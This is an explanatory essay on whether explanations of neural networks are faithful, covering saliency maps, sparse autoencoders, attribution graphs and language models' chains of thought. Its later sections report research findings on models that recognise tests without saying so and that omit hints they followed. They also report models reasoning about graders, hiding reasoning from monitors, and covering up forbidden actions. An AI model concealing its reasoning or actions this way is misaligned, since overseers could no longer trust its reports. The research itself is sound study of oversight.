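In medicine, researchers often compare an explanation with an expert's judgement. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tested seven methods on ten findings in chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined each finding as a reference, and three others outlined it independently to show how closely people agree. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but in a 2022 version of the preprint, its overlap with the reference was 26.6% worse than that of the three radiologists, and its success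 rate at pointing to the right place was 29.4% worse. Its overlap was 76% worse than the radiologists' for lung lesions but 56% better for consolidation, in which part of the lung fills with fluid or other material.

Other studies report closer agreement. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, Grad-CAM highlighted the right place in 91% of cases. But outlining a tumour on a CT scan may be easier than locating ten different findings on an X-ray.

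These figures measure how well the maps agree with people, not how faithfully they show what the network used. For the network in Rudin's example, which relied on the word "portable", a perfectly faithful map would highlight that word and score zero, while a false map that highlighted the lungs could score well. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a poor score is due to the network or the method. For tubes, pacemakers and other devices, the network was very accurate (an AUC of 0.969), but Grad-CAM pointed to the device only 36% of the time. The map may have been wrong, or the network may have recognised these patients by something else in the image.

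An explanation that scores badly can be the most useful result. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps for X-rays that a network had classified correctly, and 9 of the maps highlighted artefacts in the image. If those 9 maps are faithful, they reveal a fault that the network's correct classifications had hidden.

### Which methods pass which tests

The table covers the three kinds of test that try to measure faithfulness. A dash means that the results above don't cover the combination.

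| Method | Scrambled weights or labels | Removal and retraining | Planted cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes | Pass | Worse than random, or slightly better if squared | Find a known tag, but with false alarms |
| SmoothGrad | Passes with scrambled labels | Worse than random | Finds a known tag, but with false alarms |
| Integrated gradients | Mixed | Worse than random, or slightly better if squared | Find a known tag, but with false alarms |
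| Guided Backprop | Fails, but passes with redesigned images | Worse than random, or slightly better if squared | Best at finding a known tag, with the most false alarms |
| Grad-CAM | Passes | Good, perhaps because its maps are smooth | Less accurate than SHAP |
| SHAP | Deep version passes | Deep version does poorly | Best of five, with 69% of credit in the right area |
| LIME | – | – | Less accurate than SHAP |
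| SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad | – | Far better than random, perhaps because they remove whole objects | – |

Each of these methods has failed at least one test, and Guided Backprop can look like the best or the worst depending on the test. Nobody had designed the tested models to fool explanation tools, but people can make these tools produce misleading explanations.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing any explanation method before relying on it. A hospital could train two networks on its own kind of X-ray, one that must use a planted tag and one that ignores it, and then apply the method to both. If the method highlights the tag equally in both, the hospital can't use the method to find out whether its real network relies on a tag.

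## Do explanations built from a network's internals avoid the problem?

Heat maps and attribution scores describe how a network's output depends on its input, while mechanistic interpretability aims to describe the steps in between. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanistic explanation as a simple algorithm together with a mapping that shows where in the network each step takes place. If both parts were complete and correct, the explanation would be faithful in the strict sense, because it would describe the computation itself.

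### Changing a value inside the network

The basic experiment is activation patching. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces an internal value with the value it had on a different input, and lets the rest of the network continue as usual. If the output changes, the replaced value mattered.

On the input (1, 1), the hidden units of the OR network are h1 = 2 and h2 = 1, and the output is 2 − 1 = 1. On (0, 1), h1 = 1 and h2 = 0. Patching h2, which means copying its value from the (0, 1) run into the (1, 1) run, gives 2 − 0 = 2. Patching h1 instead gives 1 − 1 = 0. Both results are what we'd expect if h1 counts the inputs and h2 corrects the count. In the equivalent network, 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), the only hidden unit is 0 on both inputs, so patching it leaves the output unchanged. Patching therefore distinguishes two networks for which SHAP and integrated gradients have to give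 identical explanations.

But patching can put a network into states that it never reaches by itself, and its behaviour in those states may not reveal much about how it normally works. For example, patching can make the OR network output 2, which it never does on a real input because h1 = 2 and h2 = 0 never occur together.

A language model also has far too many internal values to try in every combination. Méloux and colleagues note that existing methods for finding circuits test components individually instead. If either of two components is enough to produce the output, removing just one has no effect, so a search might discard both. The size of the circuit is also partly the researcher's choice. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) choose a size, then estimate a subnetwork of that size that approximates the model's full output.

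### Rewriting activity as features

Researchers also have to decide which values to patch. Single neurons are a poor choice if superposition is common, and this is why many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders. In the simplest version, the autoencoder turns a layer's activity, a, into a list of feature strengths, f, and then tries to rebuild the activity from that list:

f = ReLU(W₁a + b₁)

â = W₂f + b₂

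Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty for using many features:

‖a − â‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The penalty makes the list short enough to read, but it guarantees some error. Suppose the activity consists of a single feature with a true strength of 1, and its direction in the dictionary is exactly right and has length 1. The autoencoder reports the strength f that minimises (1 − f)² + λf, which is f = 1 − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, it reports a strength of 0.9. Later designs reduce this shrinkage, but they still trade accuracy against the number of active features, and they miss any concept that isn't in the dictionary.

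To find out how much the error matters, researchers can put the rebuilt activity back into the language model and measure how much worse it predicts text. The usual way of reporting the result makes the damage look small. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, of which 1.7 is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable. Deleting the layer's activity raises the loss to 10, and replacing it with the autoencoder's version raises the loss to 2.3. The autoencoder has "recovered" (10 − 2.3) / (10 − 2.0) = 96% of the loss, but the avoidable part of the loss has doubled, from 0.3 to 0.6. If halving the avoidable part takes 100 times as much computation, the altered model predicts text only as well as one trained with 1% of the original computation.

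Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders into one layer usually makes a model as bad as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computation. Leo Gao of OpenAI basically agreed. He and his colleagues had measured about 10% of the computation for GPT-4, using a dictionary of 16 million features. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also thought the point was true, but warned that it is hard to convert a loss into an amount of computation. Tracing a circuit through several layers requires inserting several autoencoders, which may do more damage.

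It isn't obvious how small an autoencoder's error needs to be. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on autoencoders, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how they struggled to interpret an error that was lower but still not zero. They learned more by trying to use the features. They had predicted that a classifier built on a few readable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

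### Replacing the layers themselves

An autoencoder describes the activity at one point in a network, but not how the network computes the activity at the next point. Researchers use transcoders for that. A transcoder takes the input to part of a layer and predicts that part's output from a few active features, so it can replace that part.

Besides attention, each layer of a transformer usually has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position in the text separately. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Their largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on a typical token, and an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%.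 For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, a transcoder with 30 million features had an error of 21.7%, with about 235 features active per token.

With its MLPs replaced, the small model chose the same most likely next token as the original in only 50% of cases. The test covered only tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary text, which contains many easier tokens. But the modified model is still a surrogate with limited fidelity, even though Ameisen and colleagues trained it to reproduce the output of every MLP in the original.

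### Tracing a single answer

To explain one answer, Ameisen and colleagues repair the surrogate for that prompt. At each layer, they add back whatever the transcoder missed. They also reuse the original run's attention patterns, which determine how much each position takes from the others, and its scaling factors, which normalise the model's activity. The repaired surrogate then matches the original model's output exactly, but this isn't evidence that the explanation is right, because the repair would produce the same match even with a bad transcoder.

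The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. The strength of an edge from a feature is that feature's activity times a weight, and the strengths of the edges into a feature add up to its total input before its threshold applies. For example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The main paths run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for saying their first letters in the right positions, and from those features to "DAG".

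The approximations are easier to see here than in a heat map. Each error appears as a node with outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a reader can see that something affected the answer but not where it came from. These gaps can ruin the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a request with scrambled capitals and spelling, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to the request.

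Freezing attention also prevents the graph from explaining why the model attended to particular words. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer but doesn't show that the model attended to it because it had followed "Aunt" the first time. Ameisen and colleagues say they found many cases in which this omission made the graphs "essentially useless". In the acronym example, the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, perhaps because it acts mainly by changing the attention patterns.

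The graphs also leave out inactive features. Haiku has features for declining to answer, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. To explain why the model confidently gives a false answer, a researcher may need to know what kept those features off, but there are tens of millions of inactive features to consider.

A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so a program keeps only the nodes and edges that most influence the output. The next table shows how this pruning affected the graph for another acronym. Completeness is roughly the share of important nodes' inputs that the remaining features account for.

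| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

A person then has to label the features and group similar ones by hand. Ameisen and colleagues found that even arithmetic features were easy to mislabel. From examples of text, they took one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", when it detected a number ending in 6 being added to a number ending in 9. They could correct the label because they could test every sum of two numbers below 100, but no such list exists for the many kinds of refusal. Features can also be narrower than their labels. No single feature was active on all twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during", so the label "say 'during'" refers to a group of features that the researchers put together. The simplified diagrams they published leave out still more, including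 necessary steps that they considered boring, and the researchers did not measure how much of the behaviour those diagrams explain.

In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples therefore come from the minority of prompts on which the method succeeded by their own standard.

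### Checking the graph against the original model

Unlike most users of SHAP, Ameisen and colleagues can test the steps of an explanation by intervening in the original model. For 36 + 59, the graph showed one path working out the last digit and another estimating the rough size of the sum. When they reversed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, which supports the idea of separate paths. The last digit changed to 8, as if the model had added 9 + 9 instead of 6 + 9. But reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although adding 6 + 6 would have made the last digit 2. So the experiment supports the broad outline of the explanation more than its details.

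More general tests gave a similar result. The influence of one feature on another in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first feature in the original model. When the researchers made the same change in the repaired surrogate and the original, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but differed considerably more after further layers. Like LIME's linear model, the surrogate is accurate at one point and becomes less reliable further away.

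Making the graph easier to read can also make it less faithful. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders that each covered a single layer produced a path of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged these repetitions into features in the first layer. The merged graph is much easier to follow, but it omits the Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other in the single-layer version. If the original model also works that way, the merged graph misrepresents it.

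If single neurons are as readable as Cammarata argues, researchers could build the graphs from neurons and avoid the transcoder's errors. They would still have to deal with frozen attention, pruning and labels.

### When several explanations fit

So far we have assumed that there is one right description to approximate. Méloux and colleagues tested this assumption on networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR perfectly. They found many circuits inside it that could each compute XOR without the rest of the network, and many consistent ways to interpret the units in a given circuit. They then proposed two algorithms for XOR and searched for parts of the network that behaved like the steps of each. For both algorithms, they found several sets of parts that passed the causal tests perfectly.

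A single hidden unit can be read in two ways. In the OR network, h1 has the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs. It detects "at least one" if the cut-off is 0.5 and "both" if the cut-off is 1.5. The unit's activity fits both readings equally well, and interpreting a network with many units involves many such choices.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. One is to accept more than one explanation as long as each correctly predicts the network's behaviour or lets people control it. This is reasonable for an engineer who wants to fix a fault, but less satisfactory for a defendant who asks which of two reasons a model actually used. Another is to require stricter or additional tests, so that fewer explanations pass. It may also matter that XOR has only four possible inputs, since a task with more inputs gives a wrong explanation more chances to fail.

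*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reports a deeper problem with the causal tests. To compare a network with an algorithm, researchers use a map that translates the network's activity into the algorithm's variables. They change a variable in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether the outputs agree. The share of cases in which the outputs agree is called interchange-intervention accuracy.

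Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be mapped perfectly onto any algorithm that gives the same outputs. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activity in the hidden layers. A complex enough map can then identify the input from that activity and calculate the algorithm's variables itself. The explanation passes the test even though the map performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

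This also happens in practice. In one standard task, a language model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Sutter and colleagues took models with random weights, which can't do this task, and found maps that gave 100% accuracy on the causal test. A researcher who saw only that score would conclude that an untrained model had learned the algorithm.

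Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps, which are too simple to do the calculation themselves. But that assumes the network stores its information linearly, and there is strong evidence that some concepts are not stored that way. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be, but one of their results suggests a partial answer. Simpler maps were enough for a perfect score as training progressed, so a map's simplicity seems to carry information about what a network has learned. If so, researchers should count the map as part of the explanation and report how complicated it is.

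### Turning an explanation into a proof

A stricter approach is to use an explanation to prove something about the model. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest number in a short list, then tried to prove that each model's accuracy was above some minimum.

With 64 possible numbers and four places in the list, there are 16.8 million possible lists. Running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works. A shorter proof can use the fact that the model attends most to the largest number and copies whatever it attends to. It then only has to check that these two steps work well enough, which takes far fewer calculations. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed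 to require more understanding of the mechanism, and that a more faithful understanding gave a better guarantee.

But shorter proofs generally guaranteed a lower accuracy, because of small irregularities in the weights that didn't fit the explanation. Suppose there are 100 irregularities, and each can shift a result by 0.01 in either direction. If their directions are random, they will mostly cancel out, typically leaving a total of about 0.1. A proof that doesn't examine them individually has to allow for all of them pointing the same way, for a total of 1. Gross and colleagues identify the build-up of such errors as a main obstacle to short proofs. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center have proposed giving up certainty and treating such errors as independent unless there is a reason not to.

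Later work has extended the proofs to other small networks. Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Their explanation led to a proof that ran three times faster than checking every case and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Earlier explanations of such networks had seemed plausible but gave no useful guarantee, so the proof exposed gaps that readers had missed. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues (2024) looked for a short guarantee about the MLP in a network that does clock arithmetic. They found that each neuron calculates the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and that the sum of these areas approximates the whole area under the curve.

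Even for these networks, which have one main layer and perform one mathematical task, a complete account is either long or loses part of the guarantee. Suzuki and Wang found the same conflict between completeness and brevity in explanations of outputs. A proof at least makes it possible to measure what the shorter account loses.

### Why the laboratories changed their aims

Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained its move to practical safety problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (1 December 2025). The team said that near-complete reverse-engineering still felt far out of reach, though more time and investment might change that.

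The team's main example of the practical approach is from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested it for misaligned behaviour and found a rate of 0%, but the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activity, the rate rose to about 8%. They did not need a full account of how the model recognises a test, because they could see the change in its behaviour. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used the same case to argue for choosing tasks that connect to specific safety goals. Some readers of the team's post disagreed, and one commenter argued that people can hardly ever predict how the most important scientific breakthroughs will be useful, so demanding practical results could steer researchers away from them.

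Anthropic's newer tools are also meant to produce readable summaries of what a model represents rather than complete circuits. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another's activity in words and a second to rebuild the activity from the description. The descriptions helped auditors find cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output. However, the training rewards only accurate rebuilding, so the two models could in principle develop a private code in which a sentence helps to rebuild the activity even though its ordinary meaning is false. The researchers therefore checked their main findings with other methods.

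Another tool from 2026 is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) loosely defines a lens as anything that turns a model's activity into output that people can partly interpret, usually a list of likely words. A Jacobian is a table of slopes showing how much each number in a later layer changes when a number in an earlier layer changes slightly. The J-lens averages these tables over many positions in text to get one linear map for each layer, and uses it to read out the concepts the layer represents.

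Averaging slopes is another approximation. As with integrated gradients, averaging the OR network's slopes of 1 and 0 gives 0.5, which is not the network's slope at any input. In the J-lens, some positions also have very noisy slopes that distort the average.

Researchers soon revised the lens. One version, the R-lens, calculates the slopes using layerwise relevance propagation. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey introduced the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates*. It also sorts a layer's activity into clusters and fits a separate map to each, then combines the maps using learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. In their tests, it showed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens. But the result is still one linear map per layer, so it can't fully describe a layer that works differently in different situations. Ayonrinde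 and Lindsey ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explained that Anthropic's team had also moved away from its original goal of fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. The team now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at other levels of detail. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their text may no longer be enough to catch problems. Another is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why.

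Approximate tools may suit monitoring better than explaining why a model took a particular action. Researchers can test a monitor on models they have deliberately trained to misbehave, and count how many cases it misses. An investigator trying to explain a particular action has no known answer to check against, and needs an explanation that is right about that one case.

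## Does a language model's own account describe how it decided?

A language model's explanation of its decision may not describe how it decided. The explanation is more output from the same network, and a network can learn to write convincing explanations without learning to describe its own computation. An investigator can still ask a model why it did something, and the plain English reply is much easier to read than an attribution graph.

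An explanation that a language model writes after its answer can't have affected that answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and the model uses the text it has already generated as input for what it generates next, so the chain of thought can be part of the computation that produces the answer. It can still leave out whatever determined the answer.

### An explanation written after the answer

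In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had worked out 36 + 59. Haiku replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. But its attribution graph had shown separate paths for the sum's rough size and its last digit. If the estimate is somewhere from 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5, so the model can reach the answer without carrying.

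Carrying the 1 always gives the right sum, so Haiku's account has perfect fidelity wherever Haiku adds correctly. But the account isn't faithful, because it describes a different way of getting the same output, as the formula 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) does for the OR network. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations but had to learn to do it "in its head" without such guidance, so nothing in training forced the two skills to match.

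The graph is also an approximation. The experiments on it are decent evidence that Haiku didn't add in the way it described, but weaker evidence about how it did add. One example also can't show that models always misdescribe how they reached an answer. Attention lets a model reuse internal values it computed while working out its answer, so a correct account is at least possible.

### Reasoning written before the answer

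A network's fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can do in a row before it writes a token. The ten-layer folding network can fold ten times. To fold 1,000 times, it would have to write down its result, read it back and start again 99 times, unless it had learned the shortcut rule. Those written numbers would be part of the computation, and anyone could read them.

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought by editing that text. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. The answer depended heavily on the written reasoning in some tasks and little on it in others. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes faithfulness as depending on the task, the structure of the reasoning and the model. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also inserts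 errors, to test whether a wrong step constrains what the model writes next, and identifies task difficulty as an important factor.

An answer that changes with the text shows that the model used the text. It doesn't show that the model used nothing else.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can test whether a model's explanation omits an influence on its answer by adding a known influence to the prompt. Miles Turpin and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, the right answer to every worked example in the prompt was (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 reasoning tasks, so the models were following the cues, but only one of 426 explanations that supported a biased answer mentioned the cue.

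One question was whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" is a plausible sentence. Without the bias, the model wrote that Rooney is a soccer player and that the eighteen-yard box is part of soccer, and answered yes. With the bias, it wrote that "the eighteen" probably belonged to American football or golf, and answered no. Each explanation looks reasonable by itself, so a reader who saw only the biased one would have no reason to suspect that the examples had influenced the answer.

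These models wrote fairly short explanations. Developers have since used reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, to train "reasoning models" that write at length before answering. *Lie to Me* describes earlier work by James Chua and Owain Evans (2025) that found reasoning models substantially more faithful than ordinary ones. When a cue influenced its answer, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for an ordinary DeepSeek model.

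Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic got less encouraging results in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. There were six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and a message offering an answer obtained through unauthorised access. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged using the hint. On average, Claude did so 25% of the time and R1 39%. (*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* gives the result as less than 20%, which is true of many of the individual hints but not of the averages.)

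Some answers change by chance, so the score needs a correction. Suppose that out of 100 four-option questions, 20 answers switch to the hinted option and 4 switch to the other two options, 2 to each. Then about 2 of the 20 switches to the hinted option are probably due to chance. If the model acknowledged the hint in 5 cases, its score is 5 out of 18, or 28%, instead of 5 out of 20, or 25%.

Claude's unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than its faithful ones (about 2,060 tokens against 1,440), so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. Both models were also less faithful on the harder of the two question sets, which is worrying because people most need an explanation when they can't check the answer themselves. More reinforcement learning raised Claude's faithfulness score at first, but the score levelled off at 28% on the easier set and 20% on the harder one.

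Chen and colleagues then trained models in six environments where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hints on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six environments they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

### Is an omitted hint a false account?

A model that doesn't mention a hint may still have written down its real reasoning. The hint could have made one line of argument slightly more likely at the start, and the written argument could then have led to the answer. The account would be incomplete but not false. Alternatively, the model could have settled on the hinted answer immediately and written an argument to fit. Hint experiments count both cases as unfaithful, although the written argument produced the answer only in the first.

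Editing a model's written reasoning can help show whether its answer depends on that reasoning. If the answer was fixed before the reasoning was written, an error planted in the reasoning shouldn't change it much. But this evidence is indirect. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites an objection by Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how it works inside.

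I think the objection is right that not every omission is a lie, but the explanation still misleads someone who wants to predict the model. In the Rooney case, a reader would expect the same verdict whatever the order of the options in the examples, and would be wrong. The reader would also come away with a false belief about soccer.

Researchers can also catch inconsistent reasoning without planting anything in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used pairs of questions such as whether A is larger than B and whether B is larger than A. A model sometimes answered yes to both and gave a different argument each time, which suggests that a bias towards "yes" determined the arguments. GPT-4o-mini did this on 13% of pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with written thinking did it on 0.04%. In Chen's experiments, however, the same Claude model failed to mention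 most of the hints it used, so a low rate on one test does little to predict the result on the other.

### When the model has to write it down

A model can follow a clue such as "the answer is C" without writing anything, because doing so takes almost no work. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), Sydney Von Arx, Amy Deng and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made the clues harder, so that a model had to do a calculation to get the answer from them. They looked at cases in which a model used a clue and couldn't have got the answer without a chain of thought. Excluding one clue about cheating, they found 3 unfaithful cases in 21,272.

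The researchers also trained a detector to judge from the chain of thought whether a model had used a clue. It caught 99.3% of the cases in which the model had and wrongly flagged 0.93% of the others, even for easy clues that models often failed to acknowledge. An incomplete account can therefore still reveal the use of a clue to someone who knows what to look for.

Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) also distinguish reasoning that rationalises an answer from reasoning that computes it. They tried to get models to hide the second kind from a monitor, but the models mostly needed a lot of help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated optimisation against the monitor.

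This is the best evidence for written reasoning, and it covers many of the cases investigators worry about, such as long and complicated plans. It doesn't cover a quick judgement about a loan or job application. A model can make such a judgement without writing anything, so an influence like the applicant's race could easily be missing from the text.

### Can a model report its internal states?

A model could also report on its internal activity, apart from its written reasoning. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, published in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* in October 2025, tested whether Claude models can detect changes to that activity. The experiment added the direction for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to the model's activity. The model then had to say whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes replied that it noticed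 something connected with loudness or shouting. It did this before the concept had affected any text it could have read back, so it wasn't just interpreting its own output.

Even with the best choice of layer and strength, the model detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time. It very rarely reported a thought when there was none.

In another experiment, researchers put the unrelated word "bread" into Claude's reply and asked whether it had meant to write it. Claude normally said it was an accident. But if the researchers had also inserted the concept of bread into its earlier internal activity, Claude was more likely to accept the word as its own, and it sometimes made up a reason for choosing it. So Claude seems to consult its earlier states, but it can report one accurately and still invent an explanation for it.

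Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can report something closer to the reasons for a decision. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices about flats, loans, holidays and so on, using random weights for each feature. For flats, natural light might count twice as much as quiet. Because the researchers had set the weights, they could check the models' reports of them. The reports were fairly accurate, and became more so after the models were trained on examples of correct reports. The improvement extended to decisions that this training hadn't covered. This is promising for explaining credit decisions, although ordinary attribution methods already describe weighted sums well.

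Belinda Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict the results of interpretability experiments on themselves, such as the effect of patching an internal value. A model generally predicted these results better than another model trained to explain it, even when the other model was more capable. This suggests that a model has some useful access to its own workings. Its explanations are still predictions, so anyone relying on them needs to know how often such predictions are wrong.

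Other researchers train the chain of thought itself to be more faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares two goals for this training. Contextual faithfulness concerns how the answer changes when somebody edits the chain of thought, while parametric faithfulness concerns what happens when somebody removes the knowledge behind a reasoning step from the model's weights. The two are "related but asymmetric", so developers can't assume that training for one will achieve the other. The paper also warns that tests with a supposedly known right answer are still specific to particular tasks.

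### Newer models write less down

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report, includes a current version of the hint experiment. The Astra model does a task, and a second model, the monitor, reads its chain of thought and judges whether a hint or some other change affected the answer. Other tests measure whether the monitor can identify the steps Astra took or detect that it cheated. The monitor's score is essentially the share of real cases it catches multiplied by the share of other cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of the real cases and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72, and one that flags every case scores 0 because it clears none.

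Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because it wrote less and its chain of thought was more often empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closed at greater lengths but remained in two sets of tests. In one, on health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers while its chain of thought gave a seemingly independent reason. Turpin found the same pattern in 2023. However, Astra's final answers to those questions acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, so they sometimes disclosed an influence that the chain of thought had left out.

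Astra also has far more control over its chain of thought than Sol or GPT-5.5. OpenAI gave the models instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or alternating capital and lowercase letters. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. When asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug. It then answered correctly, although nothing it had written showed how it found the answer.

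Answering that question probably requires only recall. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can use unrelated text to hide reasoning that a task requires, which agrees with the 2025 results on hard clues. Most of its evidence of Astra evading monitors also comes from tests in which researchers told the model to evade them. But how much written reasoning a task requires depends on the model, since a stronger model may do in its layers what a weaker one has to write out.

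Anthropic's models also seem to be getting better at solving problems without putting their reasoning into words. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Mythos is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which is available to everyone. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, already kept some relevant thoughts out of its text. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of that model, reports that in about 29% of audit transcripts, its internal activity showed it considering whether it was being tested. It also occasionally reasoned internally about how a grader would score its work, with no sign of this in its written reasoning.

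Changes in architecture could let models do more reasoning that never appears as text. Astra uses recurrent depth, which generally means running some layers repeatedly before the model writes a token, much as the folding network could fold 20 times by going through its ten layers twice. Each extra pass lets a model do more steps without writing them down. OpenAI maintains that recurrent depth has little or nothing to do with Astra's lower scores, but *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the release, doubts this.

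## When is an approximate explanation good enough?

Heat maps, attribution graphs and language models' own accounts can all leave out or misstate part of what a network did. That alone is no reason to reject them, since scientists and ordinary people often learn from inaccurate explanations. Whether an approximate explanation is good enough depends on which errors it contains and what somebody wants to do with it.

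### Explaining with models that are false

The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, explains why a balloon swells at high altitude. It relates a gas's pressure P and volume V to its amount n and temperature T, where R is a constant. The law assumes that gas particles never interact. Real particles do, but at low pressure and high temperature this hardly affects the result, so the false assumption is harmless. It is also informative, because it shows that the interactions can be ignored. Philosophers call such a deliberate distortion an idealisation.

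The philosopher Will Fleisher used this idea in 2022 to defend post hoc explanations. Critics argue that these explanations can't provide much understanding because they calculate something different from the model and match it imperfectly. Fleisher accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion, because the gas law has the same flaws and still helps us understand gases. He argues that LIME's linear model has three virtues of a good idealisation. It is simple enough to follow. It shows which features make little difference by giving them a weight of zero, much as the gas law treats interactions between molecules as zero. Finally, it picks out one pattern among many, as biologists do when they use a model with an infinite, asexually reproducing population to explain why vampire bats share food. Understanding also comes in degrees, so Newton's physics can teach a student why things fall even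 though it isn't strictly true.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that falsehood isn't the problem in itself, but describes an idealisation that failed. To save computation, a Dutch government model of nitrogen pollution assumed that deposits from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while those from farms travelled much further. The model therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms and too little to roads, and the institute responsible for it later removed the assumption.

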